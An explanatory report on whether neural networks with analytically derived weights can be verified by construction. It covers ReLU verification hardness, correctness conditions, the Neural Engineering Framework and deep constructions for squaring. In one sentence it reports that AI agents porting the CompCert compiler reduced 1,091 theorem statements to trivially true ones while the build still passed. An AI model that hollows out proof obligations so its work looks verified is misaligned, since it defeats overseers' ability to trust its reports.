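# Can neural networks with analytically derived weights be verified by construction?

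## Neural networks, weights and verification

A neural network is a function built from many copies of one simple arithmetic step. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses of an image or the speed and position of an aircraft, and returns another list. Its weights, the numbers stored inside it, determine which function it computes. Almost all networks in use get their weights from gradient training, a search that adjusts the weights until the outputs on a set of examples are good enough. This produces a network that works on those examples without establishing what it computes on any other input.

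In a smaller body of work, researchers first state the target function, the input-output mapping that the network should compute, and then obtain the weights from it by formula, by solving equations, with a compiler or by explicit design. Such weights are analytically derived. This approach is attractive because the derivation may also prove what the network does.

### Layers and deep networks

The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input by A, adds b and applies the activation function to the result. Each entry of the output comes from one unit, or neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the activation function. The term "weights" usually includes the biases. The most important activation function here is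 the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max(0, z), which returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise.

In a deep network, each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The layers before the last are called hidden layers. Without activation functions, stacking layers would add nothing, because a chain of linear maps is itself a linear map. With ReLU activations, the network computes a function that is continuous and piecewise linear.

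Bollig gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers, x1 and x2. Its three hidden units compute relu(x1 − x2), relu(x2) and relu(−x2), and its output is the first plus the second minus the third. The second minus the third is always x2, and the first adds any amount by which x1 exceeds x2, so the output is max(x1, x2) for every pair of real numbers. Bollig also shows a second network of the same shape, with weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and remarks that it is less clear what this one computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93).

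Large language models are deep networks with a more elaborate design called the transformer. The network turns each token of text, which is a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark, into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, and each layer adds its output to that stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference for this description. Some layers are ordinary ones that act on each position separately, while attention layers carry information between positions. An attention head uses three matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from the vectors at the various positions. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the others, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and returns the average of the values weighted by those proportions.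 The network computes a probability for each possible next token from the final vectors.

### Gradient training

Training usually begins with random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the examples are from the desired ones. The training program uses calculus to compute the slope of the loss for each weight, which shows whether a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many times. In reinforcement learning, where an agent collects rewards from an environment, the program moves the weights towards higher expected reward instead.

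The examples guide this search. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that developers train a network on a finite set of inputs and outputs, then expect it to generalise, or behave correctly on inputs it has never met. It often does, but this expectation rests on experience with similar networks, and nothing in the training procedure guarantees that the network will generalise.

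### A rule turned into weights

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) studies networks whose weights a language model writes. One of its examples is small enough that the weights can be derived by hand. A controller reads two integer features, f1 and f2, and should take action a if f1 is at least 3 and f2 is at least 2, and action b otherwise.

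The first ingredient is a test for "f is at least c", where c is a whole number:

relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

If f is at least c, neither bracket is negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and the difference is (f − c + 1) − (f − c) = 1. If f is less than c, it is at most c − 1, because f is a whole number. Both brackets are then zero or negative, so both ReLUs return 0 and the difference is 0.

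The second ingredient combines two such tests, whose outputs g1 and g2 are each 0 or 1. The value of g1 + g2 − 1 is 1 when both tests succeed and 0 or −1 otherwise, so relu(g1 + g2 − 1) is 1 when both succeed and 0 otherwise.

The rule needs two units for each test and one for the conjunction, five in all:

| Unit | What it computes | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | relu(f1 − 2) | 1 on f1 | −2 |
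| h2 | relu(f1 − 3) | 1 on f1 | −3 |
| h3 | relu(f2 − 1) | 1 on f2 | −1 |
| h4 | relu(f2 − 2) | 1 on f2 | −2 |
| k | relu(h1 − h2 + h3 − h4 − 1) | 1, −1, 1, −1 on h1 to h4 | −1 |

An output layer then turns k into a decision by giving action a a score of 10k and action b a constant score of 5. The controller takes the action with the higher score. For f1 = 7 and f2 = 2, the first four units give 5, 4, 1 and 0, so k is 1 and the controller takes a, which scores 10 to b's 5. For f1 = 2 and f2 = 9, they give 0, 0, 8 and 7, so k is 0 and the controller takes b, which scores 5 to a's 0.

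Those two checks are only illustrations, since the algebra before them already covers every pair of whole numbers, and anyone can explain each weight in the table. But the algebra assumes that the features are whole numbers. If f1 = 2.6 and f2 = 2, then k = 0.6, and action a scores 6 and wins, although 2.6 is less than 3. The proof is still correct because it never covered fractions, but a designer who attached this network to a sensor with decimal readings would get wrong actions from it.

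### Testing and proof

A claim that a network is correct requires a specification and a domain. The specification is a precise statement of the target function or of some property the network must have, and the domain is the set of inputs the claim covers. Testing compares the network's outputs with the specification on a sample of the domain, while a proof must cover the whole domain.

A short argument from the weights of Bollig's second network reveals an error that no number of tests on positive inputs would find. On the three pairs of inputs above, the network's output is within about 0.21 of the larger number, so a tester who saw only these might well conclude that it computes the maximum slightly inaccurately. But on the inputs (−5, −3), all three hidden units return zero, so the output is just its bias, 0.07, whereas the maximum is −3. The output can never fall below 0.07, because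 its weights on the three hidden units are all positive and a ReLU never returns a negative number.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that testing cannot guarantee the absence of errors. The exception is a small, finite domain, where a tester can run the network on every input and the test amounts to a proof. With f1 and f2 each between 0 and 9, the rule above would need only 100 runs. Realistic domains are seldom that small. Katz and colleagues worked with prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which take five numerical inputs. One of their specifications says that the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while one's own flies at 1,145 or more. Trying a hundred values of each input would take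 ten billion runs and still leave gaps between the values.

A certificate is a proof that one finished network meets its specification on every input in a stated domain. The certificate for the five-unit network took a few lines of algebra, and the person writing it can follow the reasoning used to derive the weights, but an arbitrary network has no such reasoning to follow.

### Why proof is hard in general

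Verification can be a search for a counterexample. Given a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, what Sälzer and Lange call the reachability problem is to decide whether any input that satisfies the input constraints produces an output that satisfies the output constraints. If the output constraints describe forbidden behaviour, the answer "no" proves that no input satisfying the input constraints leads to that behaviour.

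The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. Once the on and off units are fixed, the network becomes a linear function and the question becomes a linear program, which fast algorithms can solve. But n units allow up to 2^n combinations, and a straightforward solver may consider every one, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains. The aircraft networks had 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. Many combinations cannot occur for any input, and skipping cases accounts for much of the success of verification tools for trained networks.

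Katz and colleagues argued that a method that is fast on all networks is unlikely, even one that avoids the cases altogether, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. Here the evidence can be a list of which units are on and which are off. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the input.

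Their argument starts from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is made of clauses such as "X1 or not X2 or X4", each of which is true if at least one of its three statements is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause becomes 1 − relu(1 − x1 − x2 − x3), which is 0 if all three entries are 0 and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the m clauses in the formula, so its output can reach m exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

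The original proof had a gap that, like the problem with the five-unit rule, concerned the input domain. Network inputs are real numbers, and the proof needs them to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added units to keep each input very close to 0 or 1, but those units also allowed one half, and when every input is one half, every clause counts as true whatever the formula. Sälzer and Lange repaired this gap and a second one in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. In Bollig's presentation of the corrected proof, the extra units compute relu(x − 0.5) + relu(0.5 − x) − 0.5, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

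Making the networks simpler helps little. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, and also when the weights and biases take only three values, one positive, one negative and zero. Narrowing the domain does not remove the difficulty either. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for one hidden layer and one output, establishing that the output never exceeds a given threshold is hard on any domain that contains even a small solid region. A fixed cap on the number of ReLUs does make a fast algorithm possible, because it also limits the number of cases to check.

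NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and it supports slightly less than people used to infer from it. NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which was still an open question when Lance Fortnow wrote Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* in November 2026. Many authors also assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time, but OpenAI refuted that assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. The new algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It does not help in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory.

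The networks in the hardness proof have analytically derived weights, and anyone can read the formula off them. Their function on inputs of 0 and 1 is also completely known, since they count the formula's true clauses. Yet it may be very hard to find out whether the count can reach m. Deriving the weights analytically settles the statement that the derivation proves, but a different question about the same network can remain as hard as before.

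The derivation of the five-unit rule happens to prove what its user cares about, without a search through cases. Can larger and more useful networks also be verified by construction, meaning that the derivation of their weights proves they meet their specification, with no separate check of the finished network? If so, for which inputs does the guarantee hold, and does it still hold under the rounded arithmetic of a real computer?

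## What "verified by construction" requires

The idea comes from software engineering. *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (Runge, Bordis and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a programmer begins with a precondition P, which holds before the program runs, a postcondition Q, which must hold afterwards, and a hole where the program should be. The programmer fills the hole in small steps, each applying one of a fixed set of rules. One rule splits the hole into two parts, provided there is an intermediate condition such that the first part leads from P to that condition and the second from there to Q. Every rule is sound, so the program meets its specification when no hole is left. The alternative is post-hoc verification, where the programmer writes the program first and looks for a proof later.

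The derivation of the five-unit controller has the same form. P is that both features are whole numbers, and Q is that k is 1 exactly when both tests succeed. The intermediate condition is that each of g1 and g2 is 1 if its test succeeds and 0 if it fails.

### Six conditions

Write T for the target function and D for the domain. Let N be the function that the derived weights define in exact arithmetic, and M the function that the machine computes when it runs the network. If the output is a single number, then for every input x

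|M(x) − T(x)| ≤ |M(x) − N(x)| + |N(x) − T(x)|.

Suppose the derivation proves that the last term is at most ε everywhere in D, and an analysis of rounding proves that the term before it is at most δ. The worst-case error of the running network is then at most ε + δ. For this to be a guarantee about a network in use, six conditions must hold:

1. The designer has an exact statement of the target function.
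2. The derivation of the weights from that statement is correct.
3. Its error bound holds on the whole domain.
4. The machine's arithmetic respects the bound.
5. The weights in use are still the derived ones.
6. Inputs reach the network in the form that the derivation assumed.

Verification requires an exact target function T(x) to compare the network's output with, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. The statement to be proved can also be exact but too weak. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents translated CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, from one proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof) to another. The first audit of the translation found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to "True", a proposition that holds trivially, although the files had built without errors. Proofs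 of those statements would have been valid but would have shown nothing about the compiler.

An incorrect derivation invalidates the argument even when the target is right. The mistake may be in the algebra or in the program that turns a specification into weights, and experience with ordinary compilers suggests that bugs in such programs are common. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs found over three years by feeding randomly generated programs to C compilers. Every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

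The error bound has to hold in the worst case. Šinkarovs observes in *Correct by Construction Machine Learning* that machine learning experts may use "correctness" to mean a low average error on certain inputs. But an error of 10 on one input in a million adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error. The bound must also cover every input the network may receive. For example, a ReLU network can approximate x² between 0 and 1 by joining the values at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on with straight lines, with an error of at most 0.0025. At x = 2, the last of these lines gives 2.9 instead of 4.

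A bound that is correct for real numbers can fail on a computer, because computers round. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studied small networks that a language model wrote from plain-language specifications. One network computes shortest paths and is exact in float32 up to a distance of 4,096, but in the less precise float16 format it is wrong from the first step of the path.

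Further training changes the weights, and a faulty copy or a deliberate edit may change them too. Changing a single weight can destroy exactness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found 567 such changes in their networks, and random tests on 20,000 inputs missed 42 of them. The condition must also cover how the network uses its weights. Engineers often build a network in one piece of software and export it to another to run it. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) list conventions that can change during export, such as how the network fills in values beyond the edge of an image. They point out that a certificate for the wrong convention is still a certificate, but for a different computation.

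The last condition concerns the surrounding software. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues verify a network that steers a car along a straight road in a cross-wind. Before the network reads the car's distance from the centre line, other code rescales it from a range of −4 to 4 metres to a range of 0 to 1. If that code skipped this step, the network would receive 0.5 for a car half a metre off centre, and on the network's scale 0.5 means the exact centre. The network would satisfy its specification and still steer wrongly. Daggitt and colleagues call the missing link between proofs about a network and proofs about the program around it the embedding gap. Their tool lets the user write the specification once, in metres, and translates it into the network's units.

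A derivation can establish the error bound and, with more work, that the bound survives rounding, but not that the target function is the intended one, that the weights have not been changed since, or that a sensor reports in the expected units. Verified software has the same weakness. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of code connecting the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. One server crashed because its developers had assumed that a single read from the network always returns a client's whole request. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, despite looking for more than eight months. Three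 research prototypes are a small sample, but these results suggest that a designer with a good proof should put the remaining effort into the specification and the inputs.

### Theorems about methods and certificates for networks

A proof can cover a way of making networks or one finished network. Compiler research has a precise version of this distinction. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, which describes the original CompCert, calls a compiler verified if it comes with a proof that, for every source program S and every output C,

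Comp(S) = OK(C) implies that C behaves as S prescribes.

A single proof of a compiler's correctness covers every program it compiles, but doesn't guarantee how often compilation succeeds. Leroy notes that a compiler that always reports an error is "verified, although useless". A theorem about a method for deriving weights can be useless in the same way if its assumptions rule out the target functions people care about.

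The alternative is to leave the translator unproved and check each output against its source. Leroy shows that this can be just as strong. If the checker is proved correct and rejects any output it cannot confirm, the unproved translator and the checker together form a verified compiler. Wang and colleagues' port uses this method for one step, assigning variables to processor registers.

A network is verified by construction only if there is a theorem about the method that produced it. The networks in *Spec2Weights* have analytically derived weights, but no theorem covers the language model that wrote them, so each network needed its own certificate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 12 of the 15 exact on a stated domain. Those guarantees are no weaker because they were proved after the networks were built. In one respect a certificate is safer than a theorem about the method, because it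 covers the actual numbers in the file, while a theorem proved on paper about a formula for the weights does not cover the script that evaluates the formula. The CompCert compiler avoids this problem because its developers wrote most of it in the proof assistant's language, so the proof is about the compiler's own code.

### Exact and approximate agreement

Some derivations give ε = 0 and others leave a small error. The error matters less when the network's output feeds a decision. One network in *Spec2Weights* reads Roman numerals from 1 to 3,999 and returns a number that is off by at most 0.0088. Rounding to the nearest whole number corrects any error below 0.5, so the rounded answer is always right. Where no rounding step follows, the specification has to include a tolerance. Five networks for invented tax schedules came within 11 cents of the true tax at every whole dollar of income up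 to $2 million, but none was exact to the cent, so whether they pass depends on the tolerance chosen beforehand.

Exactness makes it easier to verify a network built from parts. Leroy explains that running two verified compilers in sequence gives a verified compiler, provided that the relation "behaves as" is transitive, meaning that if C agrees with B and B agrees with A, then C agrees with A. Exact agreement is transitive, but agreement within a fixed tolerance is not, because errors add up from part to part, and a weight of 100 multiplies any error that reaches it by 100. An exact construction therefore needs only the proofs of its parts, while an approximate one also needs a bound on the error that accumulates across all its layers.

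### Guarantees built into the architecture

Some properties of a network hold whatever its weights are. The usual example is softmax, a final step that turns scores z1, z2, … into probabilities by the formula

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z1) + exp(z2) + …).

In exact arithmetic, softmax probabilities always add up to one, because the denominator is the sum of the numerators. This stays true however much the network is retrained, whereas retraining generally changes a function set by derived weights. But the guarantee covers only this one property of the function, and a softmax network with random weights has it too.

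Training does not seem to be a substitute for building such a property in. *Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a network without softmax cannot learn from examples to make its outputs add up to exactly one. The theorem covers networks with more weights than training examples and with real-analytic activation functions, meaning smooth ones that a power series describes near every point. If such a function is zero throughout some region, however small, it is zero everywhere.

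The proof uses this property twice. For fixed weights, the amount by which the network violates the constraint is a real-analytic function of the input, so the network satisfies the constraint either everywhere or almost nowhere. For a fixed new input, the violation is also a real-analytic function of the weights. Some weights fit all the training data but violate the constraint at that input, so the weights that satisfy the constraint make up a vanishing share of those that fit the data, as a line does of a square, and gradient descent from a random start reaches them with probability zero.

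The result is narrower than its title suggests. Outputs that sum to 1.000001 count as a violation, and the theorem doesn't establish how close to 1 training can get them. The theorem assumes that the weights that fit the data form one connected set, which is false for some datasets. It also excludes ReLU networks, because a piecewise linear function can be zero on a region without being zero everywhere.

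A designer who derives weights does not face this obstacle, because they can write down weights that a random search would never find. For example, in a network with two outputs and no softmax, the outputs add up to one for every input if the second output's weights are the negatives of the first's and the two biases add up to one.

### Lookup tables, wrong formulas and withheld derivations

A network can reproduce any finite table. For a table that assigns a number to each string of n bits, the network can use one unit for each string. The unit for a string p with c ones adds the input bits where p has a one, subtracts the bits where p has a zero, subtracts c − 1 and applies a ReLU. It returns 1 on p and 0 on every other string. The network's output is the sum of all 2^n units, each multiplied by the table's entry for its string.

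This lookup-table network is verified by construction, and the definition should include it. It seems like cheating because the table is neither economical nor explanatory, but a proof requires neither. For 32-bit internet addresses it would need about 4.3 billion units, whereas a network in *Spec2Weights* routes all of them with 226 non-zero parameters. The proof also shows only that the network reproduces the table. If somebody filled in the table by running a gradient-trained network, the proof would show that the new network copies the trained one's behaviour, but it would not explain that behaviour.

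A wrong formula is harder to classify, because the error may lie in the derivation or in the target function itself. Another network in *Spec2Weights* gives the weekday of any date from 1600 to 2399. The language model wrote one constant from memory as 4 instead of 5, and every date came out a day wrong. If the target function is the calendar, the derivation was incorrect, and the check caught the error. But if a designer had adopted the formula with the 4 as the target function, every step from formula to weights would be correct and the network would be verified by construction, even though every date would still be wrong. The proof starts from the target function as the designer wrote it down, so it does not detect errors made before that point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the example of an outdated tax schedule, which is as easy to certify as the current one.

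In the third case, a supplier derives a network correctly and sends the customer the weights but keeps the derivation private. Without the supplier's proof, the network is no better verified for the customer than a gradient-trained one, and checking it may mean solving an NP-complete problem. Being verified by construction is therefore a property of a network together with its derivation, not of the weights alone.

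The remedy in software is proof-carrying code, where the producer sends a program along with a proof, and the recipient runs a small checker on the proof without having to trust the producer. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) extends the idea to networks. Tools that verify networks are large programs with bugs of their own, so it is better for them to output a proof that a simpler program can check. Researchers did this for the verifier Marabou, first with an unverified checker, and then with one written in a prover that uses exact arithmetic, where they could prove the checker correct. A supplier of derived weights has an even simpler option. It can disclose the specification and the method, so that the customer can recompute the weights and compare.

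### Where the comparison with software stops

Verified compilers are good evidence that a proof about a translator is worth having. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues, who tested the development version of CompCert for about six CPU-years and found no wrong-code errors and none of the middle-end bugs they had found in all the other compilers.

But a compiler's source is already a program, and its correctness theorem proves only that the output does what the source does. A network's target function may also be a program. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that the program is then simpler for a stand-alone rule, but they see a use for the network where the hardware runs only neural networks, where a larger model mixes learned parts with exact ones, or where researchers need a test case with a known answer. If the target function is a formula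 from physics or engineering, the formula is itself a model, and no theorem about the network's weights can show that this model is accurate.

A compiler's source and target languages also have fixed meanings, which its developers wrote out in full before proving anything. The meaning of a list of weights, by contrast, depends on the software and hardware that run it, including the order in which a chip adds numbers. George and colleagues wrote out fixed meanings for a range of network operations, but their proofs don't cover the fast graphics-processor routines, which the user has to trust. CompCert likewise relies on an unverified assembler and linker. However, engineers seldom modify a program after compiling it, whereas they routinely train a network further.

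## Solving for weights from a formula

When the target function is a formula, such as x², a designer can derive a network's weights from it analytically, without gradient training, in two broad ways. One is to fix most of the network in advance and solve linear equations for the remaining weights, so that the output matches the formula as closely as possible on average, though this does not bound the worst-case error. The other is to work out where the network's graph should bend, and by how much, and to prove a bound on the error at every input.

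### The Neural Engineering Framework

Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson presented the Neural Engineering Framework (NEF) in a 2003 book as a way to build models of brain circuits that carry out a stated computation. Researchers have since used it to build Spaun, a large functional model of the brain, and to program neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons. The fullest recent account is Stöckel's *Harnessing Neural Dynamics as a Computational Resource* (2021).

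In the NEF, a group of n neurons represents a short list of numbers x. Neuron i responds to x with the activity

a_i(x) = G(α_i (e_i · x) + β_i).

The encoder e_i is the direction to which the neuron is most sensitive. The gain α_i sets how steeply it responds, and the bias β_i sets where it begins to respond. G is the response curve, which in a brain model turns electric current into pulses per second. If G is ReLU, the group is an ordinary hidden layer.

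The designer chooses the encoders, gains and biases, or draws them at random, and then keeps them fixed. In one of Stöckel's examples, each of ten neurons gets a random starting point between −1 and 1 and a random top rate between 10 and 50 pulses per second, and solving two linear equations gives its gain and bias. The neurons' responses must differ because the output can only be a weighted sum of them.

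The weights in that sum are the decoders, and they are the only part that depends on the target function f. The designer picks sample inputs x_1, …, x_N and looks for the decoders d_1, …, d_n that minimise

Σ_k (Σ_i d_i a_i(x_k) − f(x_k))² + λ Σ_i d_i².

The first term adds up the squared errors at the samples. The second, called regularisation, penalises large decoders, which would amplify any noise in the activities. Because the expression is quadratic in the decoders, setting its slope to zero gives a set of linear equations, with the solution

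d = (Γ + λI)⁻¹ Υ, where Γ_ij = Σ_k a_i(x_k) a_j(x_k) and Υ_j = Σ_k a_j(x_k) f(x_k).

Γ is the Gram matrix, which records how much the responses of each pair of neurons overlap, and I is the identity matrix. *Floating-Point Multiplication Using Neuromorphic Computing* (Dubey, Kothari and Rao, 2020) gives the formula without the penalty and describes the resulting weights as "analytically determined".

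A network of two ReLU neurons illustrates the formula. Let a_1 = relu(1 + x) and a_2 = relu(1 − x), with samples at −1, 0 and 1 and no penalty. The activities at the samples are 0, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 0, so Γ has 5 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. For the target f(x) = x, Υ is (2, −2) and the decoders are 1/2 and −1/2. The output is (1 + x)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = x, which is exact everywhere between −1 and 1. For f(x) = x², Υ is (2, 2), both decoders are 1/3, and the output is 2/3 for every input in that range. These two neurons can only produce straight lines there, and the flat line at 2/3 has the smallest total squared error at the three samples.

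The approximation error tends to fall with the square root of the number of neurons. With 20 neurons, Stöckel got a root mean squared error of 0.01 for x and 0.03 for 2x² − 1, but 0.26 for the hardest of his four examples.

Connecting one group of neurons to another takes no further solving. The weight from neuron j in the sending group to neuron i in the receiving group is the product of j's decoder and i's encoder, so the full weight matrix is W = ED (Stöckel and Eliasmith, 2019, *Passive nonlinear dendritic interactions as a computational resource in spiking neural networks*). Between two groups of 1,000 neurons that pass on a single number, applying the decoders and then the encoders takes 2,000 multiplications, while using the full matrix takes a million.

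### Recurrent weights

A recurrent network feeds its own output back as input, so its state changes over time. The NEF can give such a network weights that make the state follow a chosen differential equation dx/dt = f(x). The connections between neurons smooth the signals they carry, and a simple model of this smoothing is

τ dx/dt = −x + u,

where u is the incoming signal and the time constant τ measures how slowly the connection reacts. If the feedback connection delivers u = τf(x) + x, the two x terms cancel and dx/dt = f(x) remains. The designer therefore solves for decoders of τf(x) + x instead of f(x), and multiplies them by the encoders as before.

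To make a network remember a number, for instance, the designer sets f to zero, so the feedback has to reproduce x. If the decoders return x + e(x) instead, the state drifts at the rate e(x)/τ. With τ at a tenth of a second and a decoding error of 0.01, the remembered number drifts by 0.1 every second.

Exact decoders would stop this drift, but they would not guarantee that the network stays stable when disturbed. *Mapping low-dimensional dynamics to high-dimensional neural activity* (Barak and Romani, 2020) replaces the numerical fit with a formula for one standard case, the ring model, in which neurons represent an angle through a bump of activity centered on the neurons that prefer it. With infinitely many neurons, the decoders recover the angle exactly. However, the bump is stable only if each neuron responds to more than half of the circle. When the angle moves steadily, the activity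 also drifts away from the intended pattern, although the decoded angle stays correct. The moving network would therefore meet a specification for its output but not one for the activity of its individual neurons.

### What a least-squares solution guarantees

The derivation of the decoders proves that no other decoders give a smaller penalised error at these samples. But this is a weak specification, since it does not bound the error at any particular input.

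One reason is that it concerns an average. In the two-neuron example, the flat line at 2/3 is wrong by 2/3 at x = 0. Decoders of 1/4 each would give a flat line at 1/2, which is never wrong by more than 1/2 between −1 and 1. This line is not the least-squares solution because its squared errors at the samples add up to 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the line at 2/3. In general, if the root mean squared error over N samples is r, the error at one of them can be as large as r√N. For r = 0.01 and 1,000 samples, that is 0.32.

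The other reason is that the sum covers only the samples. *Low Sensitivity Interpolation Using Feed-Forward Neural Networks With One Hidden Layer* (Martin, 1991) shows how to invert one matrix to get weights that make a network with m hidden units pass exactly through m + 1 given points. Larger weights in the first layer also make the network as flat as desired at those points, so a little input noise hardly changes the output there. But if the network is flat at every point, its output has to change between them. Suppose the target is T(x) = x and the points are 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. As the weights grow, the network approaches a staircase with a step just before each point, so its output is still close to 0 when x is just below 0.1. The worst-case error is therefore almost 0.1, even though the error at the samples is exactly zero.

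A designer can close this gap after the solve with the help of Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Let L_N be such a constant for the network and L_T one for the target, and suppose that the samples on a line are h apart. No input is then further than h/2 from a sample, so

worst-case error ≤ largest error at a sample + (L_N + L_T) h/2.

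For a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLUs, multiplying each unit's input weight by its output weight and summing the absolute values of the products gives a valid L_N. In Martin's staircase L_N is very large, so the bound would reveal the problem. The proof is sound, but it certifies only one finished network, and the number of samples it needs grows quickly with the number of inputs.

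A threshold after the sum can make a rough fit good enough, as rounding did for the Roman-numeral network. Dubey and colleagues used the NEF to build a multiplier for 32-bit floating-point numbers. It combines two bits by adding them and returning 1 if the sum is at least 1.5, so an error below 0.5 doesn't change the result. With fewer than 200 neurons per bit, they found one wrong bit in 48 in the main component, and with 300 they found none. A proof that the error always stays below 0.5 would guarantee this result, but least squares does not provide such a proof.

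### Random hidden layers in machine learning

Random-feature models and extreme learning machines are machine learning versions of this method. They draw the hidden weights from a fixed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and solve only for the output layer. This avoids gradient training, but because the distribution does not depend on the target, these models often need thousands of neurons to compete with trained networks.

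In 2023, Bolager, Burak and colleagues, in *Sampling weights of deep neural networks*, proposed choosing the hidden weights with the target in view. Each hidden unit comes from a pair of inputs, p and q. Its weight vector is (q − p)/‖q − p‖², and its bias is set so that, with ReLU, the unit returns 0 at p and 1 at q. The method favours pairs between which the target changes fast, drawing each with a probability proportional to

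|f(q) − f(p)| / ‖q − p‖.

For x² between 0 and 1, this ratio is p + q, so most of the units end up near 1, where the function is steep. The rule is not ideal for this function, because a piecewise linear network should bend where the target curves, and x² curves equally everywhere. On real tasks, however, Bolager and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of gradient-trained networks, with construction faster by orders of magnitude.

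The method gains speed, but its guarantee still concerns average error. Bolager and colleagues prove that, for a class of functions suited to networks with one hidden layer, some choice of pairs gives a mean squared error below a constant divided by the number of hidden units. They also prove that networks of this form can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired at every input. But this second theorem does not specify the network size needed, and neither result ensures that a particular random draw will produce a good network.

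### Squaring with a known worst case

For a function as simple as x², a designer can avoid sampling and join exact values with straight lines, as in the earlier example with ten pieces. With the range from 0 to 1 cut into eight equal pieces, the line between k/8 and (k + 1)/8 has slope (2k + 1)/8, so the slope starts at 1/8 and increases by 1/4 at every cut. A ReLU unit relu(x − c) adds a bend at c, which gives the weights directly:

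N(x) = relu(x)/8 + (1/4)[relu(x − 1/8) + relu(x − 2/8) + … + relu(x − 7/8)].

The error has an exact formula too. On a piece from a to b, the straight line is (a + b)x − ab, and

N(x) − x² = (a + b)x − ab − x² = (x − a)(b − x).

This error is zero at both ends, positive in between and largest in the middle, where it equals ((b − a)/2)². The pieces are 1/8 wide, so the worst-case error is (1/16)² = 1/256, or about 0.004. The designer therefore knows both the size of the largest error and where it occurs.

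The network's output is never too low, so subtracting 1/512 from it would halve the worst-case error. But the network would then no longer return exactly 0 for an input of 0, which can matter to later computations.

With n pieces the error is 1/(4n²), so an error of one in a million requires 500 hidden units. No other arrangement of a single hidden layer can do much better. In *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, Yarotsky (2016) proved that for any smooth function that isn't a straight line, the number of units in a single hidden layer must grow at least in proportion to 1/√ε as the permitted error ε shrinks.

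### Yarotsky's deep construction

More layers remove this limit. Yarotsky starts from a "tooth", a function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the range and falls back to 0 over the second:

g(x) = 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − 1/2) + 2 relu(x − 1).

Applying g to its own output gives two teeth, and applying it again gives four. After s applications, the function g_s is a sawtooth with 2^(s−1) teeth. Each application adds only three units but doubles the number of teeth.

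Let f_m be the function that joins the values of x² at 2^m equal pieces, so that f_0(x) = x and f_3 is the eight-piece network. Going from f_(m−1) to f_m adds a cut in the middle of every piece. The old line is too high there by a quarter of the squared width of the piece, which comes to 4^(−m). The correction is therefore zero at the old cuts, 4^(−m) at the new ones and straight in between, which is exactly a sawtooth of height 4^(−m). Adding up the corrections gives

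f_m(x) = x − g_1(x)/4 − g_2(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m,

with a worst-case error of 2^(−(2m+2)). According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), Yarotsky was the first to notice this link between sawtooth functions and squaring.

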